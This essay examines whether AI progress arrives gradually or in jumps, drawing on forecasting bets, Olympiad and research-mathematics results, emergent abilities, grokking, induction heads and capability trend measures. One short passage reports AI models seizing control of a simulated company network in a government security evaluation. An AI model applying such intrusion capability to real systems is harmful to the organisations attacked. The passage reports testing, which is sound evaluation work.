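The surprise at ChatGPT was much larger than the technical step behind it. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. GPT-3 could write passable essays and translate between languages, but it often continued a request instead of answering it. In early 2022 OpenAI released versions trained further on human ratings to follow instructions. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained for conversation with much the same method, on a free website.

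Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* compares the public's shock to the one in 1997. The comparison works quite well, because in both cases most people became aware of a long run of improvement through a single event. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

GPT-3 scored 44 percent on the MMLU exam questions. OpenAI reported scores of 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, and 86 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before releasing ChatGPT, so it already had a better model when the public was reacting to ChatGPT.

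This case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advances seem sudden to people who haven't followed the earlier ones. But going from 44 to 86 percent took less than three years, so it doesn't show that progress was slow.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, who write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, while arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano recorded his estimate as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as more than 16 percent in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent.

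Other forecasters also thought gold was unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 2.3 percent.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. A commenter under the original post reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

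Yudkowsky therefore did better, but only to a limited extent. He had given an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67 percent to 33. Had no AI won gold, the same person would have moved only to about 52 percent for Christiano. Some commenters thought even two to one was too much, because neither man had spent long on the question. Yudkowsky's stated probability was also well below 50 percent, although he had called it a minimum.

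Christiano wrote in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because a loss would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth growth in machine learning. He also said before the result that the bet tested little about extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and little about crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. Even with these qualifications, the result counted noticeably against him by his own standard.

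The size of the step also matters. Scientific American described the Olympiad's problems as the sort that AI had failed at spectacularly until that year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) disagrees, and has better evidence on difficulty. It uses ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, that run from 5 for an easy problem to 50 for a brutal one. The five problems the AI systems solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, and no AI found even the right answer, let alone a proof.

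Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, and another Google model had solved one rated 30 in the months before the 2025 contest. Epoch AI therefore sees the gold mostly as a gain in reliability, with five complete proofs from a single submission. Christiano's separate doubt about the hardest problem seems to have been more accurate than his forecast about gold.

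The scores also support the incremental reading. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's system scored 28 points in 2024, which earned silver, while gold required 29. One more point would have settled the bet a year earlier without making the system noticeably better at mathematics.

However, the way the systems worked also changed greatly, which the marks do not measure. In 2024 experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 the model read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

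### Open problems in 2026

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a clever teenager can find in a few hours. Research mathematics has no such guarantee, and in early 2026 many mathematicians thought AI was still weak at it. However, Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that by January AI had helped solve several of the many open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

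In the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (February 2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was, at least at the moment, "not so good at making a creative leap". She and ten colleagues had given AI companies a test of ten research problems and kept the solutions secret.

More results followed quickly. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In the summer it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Later that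 month it said a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the groups (about 234) fully solve the problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. Ninety of the results concern problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. Forty-two percent came with a complete computer-checked proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

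The cost fell as well. The Navier–Stokes work took a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's top subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

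Two even more famous results came in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mowshowitz notes in his weekly survey of AI news that the computer-checked version was 17.4 million lines long, and that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Three days later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The result means that certain formulas that are easy to write down can't be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication.

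The number of problems solved suggests a steep trend that people could see at the time. There was one major result in May, ten in the summer, more than a hundred in September and several hundred in October. By then, it was reasonable to expect a proof of a very famous conjecture before long. But the trend was only months old, so nobody could have seen it in February, when Williams gave her assessment.

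It is also a poor set of measurements, because the companies chose the problems and decided what to announce. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had given a cost of under $2,000 for each of its ten solutions but not the number of problems it had tried without success. The October release did say that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and it had results on roughly 9 percent of them. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45 percent success rate in an earlier announcement. If you plotted the success rate instead of the number of solutions, AI would seem to have got worse at mathematics that autumn, presumably because the two sets of problems weren't equally hard.

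Secrecy makes jumps look bigger from outside. When the ten summer results came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how far the new model was ahead of the best earlier ones at this kind of work. People at OpenAI could presumably watch the model improve during training, while everyone else saw the results on the day they were released.

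The Riemann hypothesis is harder to fit to a steady trend, because even a graded measure of progress on it changes abruptly. It concerns certain zeros of a function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they all lie on its centre line. Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge.

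One of OpenAI's October papers proved that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. This narrowed the region where zeros might lie from a width of 1 to three quarters. No one had narrowed it by any fixed amount in more than a century and a half. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude narrowed it to a line.

That was a jump by almost any standard, though it came in two steps. The first was itself a surprise. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who remarked that nobody had imagined proving this intermediate result without also proving the whole hypothesis. Anyone who took the October paper seriously had only a few weeks' warning of what might follow.

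Whether AI's progress in mathematics looks gradual or sudden depends on whether we look at overall ability or particular problems. Overall ability rose steeply over 2026 through several visible stages, while AI solved particular problems suddenly, including some that had gone unsolved for generations. Citing only one of these facts would be misleading. The overall rise also took only months, so it is much weaker reassurance than the seventy years of steps on Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder.

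### Thirty-two independent points

Elliptic curves are useful here because each record is a number with a date. These curves have equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + Ax + B$, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are fractions. They can construct new points from a few known ones. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to produce infinitely many more, so a higher rank means a richer set of solutions.

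Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) traces the record for the rank of an elliptic curve. The record was at least 24 in 2000 and rose to at least 28 in 2006, when Noam Elkies found a new curve. It did not reach 29 until 2024. On 20 August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with Claude, reached 30, and three days later they reached 31. Their prompt was fairly simple, and Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reprints part of it.

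We can size this with the same formula that AI Impacts used for ships and explosives. From 2006 to 2024 the record rose by one, or 1/18 of a rank a year. At that rate, two more ranks should have taken 36 years, and they took two, so the jump is 34 years. But if you start in 2000, the record had been rising by five ranks in 24 years, and the jump is only

$$\frac{31 - 29}{5/24} - 2 \approx 7.6 \text{ years}.$$

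The first calculation gives a moderate discontinuity and the second gives none. Ranks are also whole numbers, so this record can rise only in jumps.

By November the record was at least 32, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that the race showed AI's current limits. The searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. AI had taken this human idea much further than people had, but the deeper question of whether ranks can grow forever is still open. This fits the critics' picture of one advance building on another. It also shows that a dramatic record can be set without a new idea, and that AI's progress in 2026 was uneven even within number theory.

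### A simulated company network

The change was even starker in computer security. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't mean that they could take over any real company. Still, the success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs between one generation of models and the next.

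It is much less clear how large a change in skill this required. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would be zero whether it failed at the first obstacle or the last. There had also been some warning, since another model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time in April. Going from an easy network to the hardest one in eight months is fast, but models already had some of the ability before then.

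### Pass marks and graded scores

Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from the type of test. The result of a pass-or-fail test, such as winning a match, getting a gold medal or taking over a network, can only change all at once, even when a graded score would show earlier improvement. Chess ratings rose for decades before and after Deep Blue's victory, and Google's Olympiad score was one point short of gold the year before it won. Part of the abruptness also arises because the chances of success at each step of a long task multiply, so a model that gets slightly better at each step can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

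Critics of the threshold premise prefer graded scores, which make AI progress look gradual. People who expect sudden change tend to point to the moments when AI first passes a test. The right measure depends on what you want to know. Graded scores are usually more useful for predicting how the next model will perform. But if you run a network that is secure only because AI can't yet break into it, you need to know when AI can, however gradually its skills improved beforehand.

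Progress is sometimes sudden even when measured by graded scores. AlexNet cut a graded error rate by more than a third in a year, and the strip of possible Riemann zeros kept its full width until 2026. Yudkowsky's point about hindsight also applies, because Christiano wanted to extrapolate trends but couldn't find a useful one for Olympiad mathematics in 2021.

Even when a good graded score exists in advance, people may not use it well. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also made predictions about two graded tests, MMLU and MATH (a set of competition problems). The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had assigned probabilities of only 7.2 percent to the MMLU result that AI later achieved and 9.3 percent to the MATH result. Specialists did better, at 25 and 21.4 percent, but they too had expected slower progress.

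Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, including ones about climate and weapons, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the existing trend. This is only modest evidence for relying on trends, because many of the questions concerned things that hardly change from year to year, where extending the trend is bound to do well.

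## How steady training can produce abrupt skills

The steadiest trend in AI is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives the correct token probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39, and 50 percent gives 0.69. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

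Scaling laws are formulas that predict this average from the size of the model, the amount of training text and the compute. They are usually power laws. For compute $C$, with constants $a$ and $b$ that researchers fit to smaller models,

$$\text{loss} = a\,C^{-b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11 percent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that curves like this have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The curves relate loss to what goes into training, not to dates, so loss can still start falling faster from one year to the next, as it did at OpenAI in 2026.

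But people want models that can add numbers or write programs, and you can't tell from a smooth loss curve when a model will be able to do either.

### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of emergent abilities in language models, skills that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, did much better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters, so the size needed for arithmetic differed between model families.

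A second test, Word in Context, checks whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design, but with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. Even GPT-3's developers, who knew their model as well as anyone, had misjudged what more scale would do.

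These examples seemed to support people who expect thresholds. Wei and colleagues described performance as near random until "a certain critical threshold of scale". They also warned that strict scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump.

### Ten steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that warning into a general explanation. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

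| Reliability per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a model must get ten independent steps right to finish a task. Raising its accuracy on each step from 0.5 to 0.8 gets three more steps right on average, but the model still finishes only about 11 percent of the time. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct step and raises the completion rate from about 35 percent to 90 percent. A test that records only finished tasks therefore misses most of the early progress. At an accuracy of 0.5, the model finishes about 0.1 percent of the time, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

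Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and related models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. As model size increased, accuracy jumped if every digit had to be right, but performance improved smoothly if they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule.

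"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of them appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none. The paper also produced the effect on purpose by giving image classifiers credit only when they classified several images in a row correctly. Under that rule, classifiers that had been improving steadily seemed to gain a new ability suddenly.

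This explains many of the early examples and supports the critics of the threshold premise. But Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones look like mirages.

### When the world scores all or nothing

If an AI paying a bill gets only nine of the account number's ten digits right, the payment won't reach the intended account. A program with one fatal mistake may not run. In cases like these, an all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, and the jump in usefulness is a real threshold effect even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

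Like Yudkowsky, Shah and colleagues worry that researchers may pick the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. They add that it isn't clear whether researchers can predict the strict score from the graded one.

Graded scores don't always remove the jump, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On MMLU and a second exam benchmark, C-Eval, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The same turning point appeared with two graded measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This conflicts with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings on other tests, so the choice of score can't explain every jump.

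Some tasks also require a network of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard kind of language model network, can't solve without enough layers. This threshold is real, but each level of difficulty has its own, so a growing network would pass many small thresholds rather than one big one.

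### Grokking

Some abrupt changes happen within a single training run. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues taught a small network division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. They trained it on half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the rest.

Within 1,000 training steps, the network correctly solved nearly all the equations it had seen, because it had memorised them. On unseen equations, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000. Then its answers to these began to improve, and by almost a million steps they were nearly perfect because it had found a general rule.

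Strict scoring can't explain this, because the loss on the unseen equations, a graded measure, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. Somebody watching that curve would have concluded the training was failing.

The published graph makes the change look more sudden than it was, because its time scale is logarithmic and the climb took up most of the million steps. Power and colleagues also found the long delay mainly when the network had barely enough examples to learn the rule. With more data, performance on seen and unseen equations stayed closer together. Grokking therefore shows that a late, unexpected improvement is possible, but it doesn't show that large language models often learn this way.

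### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports an abrupt change in a setting closer to ordinary language models. Suppose a text has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model now reaches "Durs". An induction head finds the earlier "Durs", picks up the "leys" that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict "leys". It depends on another part of the network, in an earlier layer, that labels each token with the one before it.

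The experiment followed 34 models through training. The researchers measured how well a model used earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there, which means the later token's advantage in probability rose from under 16 percent to roughly 49 percent. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

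Models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, never showed the sudden improvement in learning from context. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them. One-layer models now improved suddenly too, and deeper models did so earlier than before. When the researchers removed induction heads from small trained models, the models lost most of their ability to learn from context.

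This is good evidence of a real internal change, at least in small models. In large models, the evidence is only that the two things happened together, sometimes based on as few as 15 snapshots of the whole training run. The change also made some predictions worse, such as "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had twice followed "Mrs".

The timing of an abrupt change can still follow a rule. In a simplified version of the problem, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of text the model reads at once, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

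### Predicting a skill before it appears

The simplest forecast uses loss. If a skill appears once loss falls below some level, a scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that level. But you usually learn the level only after some model has passed it.

A second method uses fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how researchers have used fine-tuning to make a skill appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They vary the number of examples, fit a curve, and work out when the skill should appear in models that haven't been fine-tuned.

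van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give small models hints instead. A model that can't solve a maths problem might manage it after seeing the first 60 percent of a worked solution. As the hints grow, accuracy rises smoothly, even in models that score near zero without them. In its simplest form, their law is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}},$$

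where $C$ is the logarithm of training compute, $H$ is the size of the hint and the researchers fit the three $\beta$s to small models. More help and more compute have similar effects, so the small models' scores with hints show how a large model should do without any. To get the forecast, you set $H$ to zero.

The best test used Delphi, a family of models trained the same way with different amounts of compute. The method used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict how a model trained with $10^{23}$ would do on school maths problems. The larger model got 25.9 percent right, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score. An ordinary scaling law, fitted to the same small models without hints, was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. In one case, the ordinary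 method predicted almost 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent.

These results are impressive, but the large models already existed, so nobody was forecasting something unknown. The method also needs a correct worked solution to each problem. In the Delphi forecast, a stronger model that had been given the solution guided the weaker ones.

### The luck of the training run

The Delphi forecast also relied on training several copies of most of the models. With only one copy at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) helps explain why. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 copies of a small network at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random elements of training, and then tested the copies on 40-digit numbers.

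At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. If you trained only one network per size, you would see roughly that jump. The two groups remained when the researchers used a graded score, so this isn't the effect Schaeffer and colleagues described.

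Researchers made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layer of each copy differently, and trained them further on news articles mixed with a few exam questions. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions, while others scored near zero. With a model three times as large, all the copies scored around the guessing level or above.

Companies can't afford to train a very large model 200 times, so they train it once. Suppose the chance of learning some skill is 10 percent at one size, 50 percent at the next and 90 percent at the one after that. A company that trains one model at each size has a 10 percent chance of first seeing the skill at the smallest size, 45 percent at the middle size and about 40 percent at the largest. The chance of learning the skill rises steadily with size, but the company can't know in advance which model will have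 it. If the company trained 20 models at the smallest size, it would have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one learn the skill.

Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the chances themselves. Highly successful copies first appeared when the networks reached three layers, well before most copies succeeded. This threshold marked the point where the skill became possible, and a company that trained only one network per size could easily have missed it.

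### How much warning this gives

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate used earlier, it takes a little over four years to go from $10^{20}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. If people could use hints to predict a dangerous skill that far ahead, they would have plenty of time. A company could also train the small models shortly before a large run and use the results to decide whether to go ahead.

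There is much less warning time during a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models and watched for the first of the two parts of the induction mechanism. That part formed about 975 steps before the skill appeared, which is roughly 15 percent of the steps between the start of training and the skill's appearance. The best rule based on training loss gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

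Across 80 small runs, the early sign typically came 84 percent of the way to the skill. If the same fraction held in a 100-day run, the sign would come about nine days before a skill that appeared on day 60, but only seven and a half hours before one that appeared at the end of day 2, as induction heads might in a large model. Nobody has shown that the fraction holds for large models or for more complicated skills.

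False alarms are also a problem. Howe built an artificial language in which the first part of the skill was useful for another reason, then trained ten models that couldn't develop the full skill. The alarm went off for all ten. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour, produced no false alarms. But you can only write such a rule if you understand how the skill works.

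All of these methods extrapolate from test results, so they only cover skills that somebody has already thought of and written a test for. Even a good forecast can miss abilities the developer never saw, which users may later bring out by prompting a model in a new way or connecting it to tools. Shah and colleagues call such discoveries potentially destabilising, because they could improve models that millions of people already use, without any new training.

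### A threshold in reasoning

Shah and colleagues also consider whether reasoning itself might have a threshold, with many new abilities arriving together once an AI can think coherently enough. They find this kind of argument for future jumps the most convincing. One precedent is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues reported that it beat ordinary prompting on maths problems only in models of around 100 billion parameters.

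The DeepMind paper still predicts that such thresholds will have a small effect. The 100 billion figure was only the size at which models began to do better by writing out the steps than by answering directly. Average performance with the steps written out improved smoothly with size. Many other technologies also have thresholds, but large jumps in those technologies are rare.

Results on individual tests partly support this. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks where scores went from chance to over 90 percent. Their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test about judging bets, each involved an increase in training compute of roughly ten times or more.

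Steady reductions in a model's error rate also produce significant jumps in its success on long tasks, though usually with some partial successes along the way. If a model has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake on each of $n$ steps, it completes the task with a probability of about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Raising the success rate from 1 to 90 percent requires $n\varepsilon$ to fall from 4.6 to 0.105, so the error rate must fall by a factor of about 44, however long the task is. If each new model halves the error rate, this takes five or six models, while going from 10 to 50 percent takes fewer than two.

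Their other reason is weaker. Low base rates for jumps are drawn from many separate technologies, whereas coherent reasoning is part of almost every long task, so a gain in coherence could remove many of the usual bottlenecks to overall progress at once.

The paper also came out before the jump in OpenAI's models' performance on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. That jump was larger than any of the cases the paper found.

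## Measures of overall AI progress, and whether the trend has steepened

To track overall progress, researchers combine results from many tasks, so that a jump on one barely moves the total. On most of these broader measures, AI has improved faster since about 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. But each measure leaves out something important, and what is left out varies between measures.

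### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that can be written as

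$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

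In March 2025, when the best models had reached a horizon of about an hour, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

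Halving the doubling time makes a big difference to a forecast. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every seven months, a year later it will be

$$27 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 89 \text{ hours},$$

or a little over two working weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be

$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 272 \text{ hours},$$

or nearly seven weeks. After two years the forecasts are about 290 hours and 2,700 hours, and the second of these is more than a year's work for one person.

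At the old rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. METR reported almost four times that, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check, because the tasks changed between the two dates.

Critics have several complaints about the graph. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. This matters a lot to anyone relying on the AI. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to two and a half hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to six minutes. But METR finds that the 80 percent horizon has grown at a similar rate, so the objection applies to how capable AI is, not to how fast it's improving.

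Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If every time were twice as long as it should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the times were off by a different factor for long tasks than for short ones.

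Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed the easy 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so it can't explain the faster growth since then and, if anything, made earlier progress look faster than it was.

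The biggest problem with the recent figures is that they rest on few long tasks. In a January revision, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate of 12 hours with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. At the old rate, going from 5 hours to 66 would take 26 months, so a single estimate like this can't show whether the trend has steepened. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, which is why the 27-hour figure in November required new ones.

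### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-curve. Mowshowitz says this is because the questions tend to be closer in difficulty than their designers think. Once a model can answer some of them, its score rises quickly, then levels off because few questions are left to get right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Index scores can therefore keep rising through gains on hard benchmarks after models have reached the top of the easy ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

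You can easily make progress in a series like this appear to speed up by choosing where to start and divide it. Among scores published by Epoch AI, the highest rose from 147.1 with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro in October, then to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Measured this way, the rate of progress tripled, from 0.6 points a month to 1.7. But if you start two weeks earlier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, and divide the period at GPT-5's release in August, progress was about 1.3 points a month before and 1.2 after. Most of these scores are also uncertain by about two points either way. The change in 2024 is more convincing because it is based on a much longer record.

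Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has a true scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether an improvement in score from 130 to 140 is as large as one from 140 to 150. If the units shrink as the score goes up, steady progress will look like acceleration. This is a problem both for those who say that AI is speeding up and for critics who say that it has advanced gradually.

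One partial answer is to check whether measures with different scales bend at about the same time. Epoch AI compared four and found that three had accelerated, mostly with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that models attempt without outside tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise finds that a single curve, doubling about every five months, fits its results well from June 2023 to February 2026. (A language model estimated the human times for those tasks, so they are less reliable than METR's.)

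The three measures that accelerated aren't very independent, though. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which AI companies rarely do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, measures how well each model predicts code from the company's codebase before any reinforcement learning.

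GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to solve major open problems in mathematics. These differences look tiny, and they mean that the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

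Most of the decline in loss is recent. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. METR calculated from the same data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

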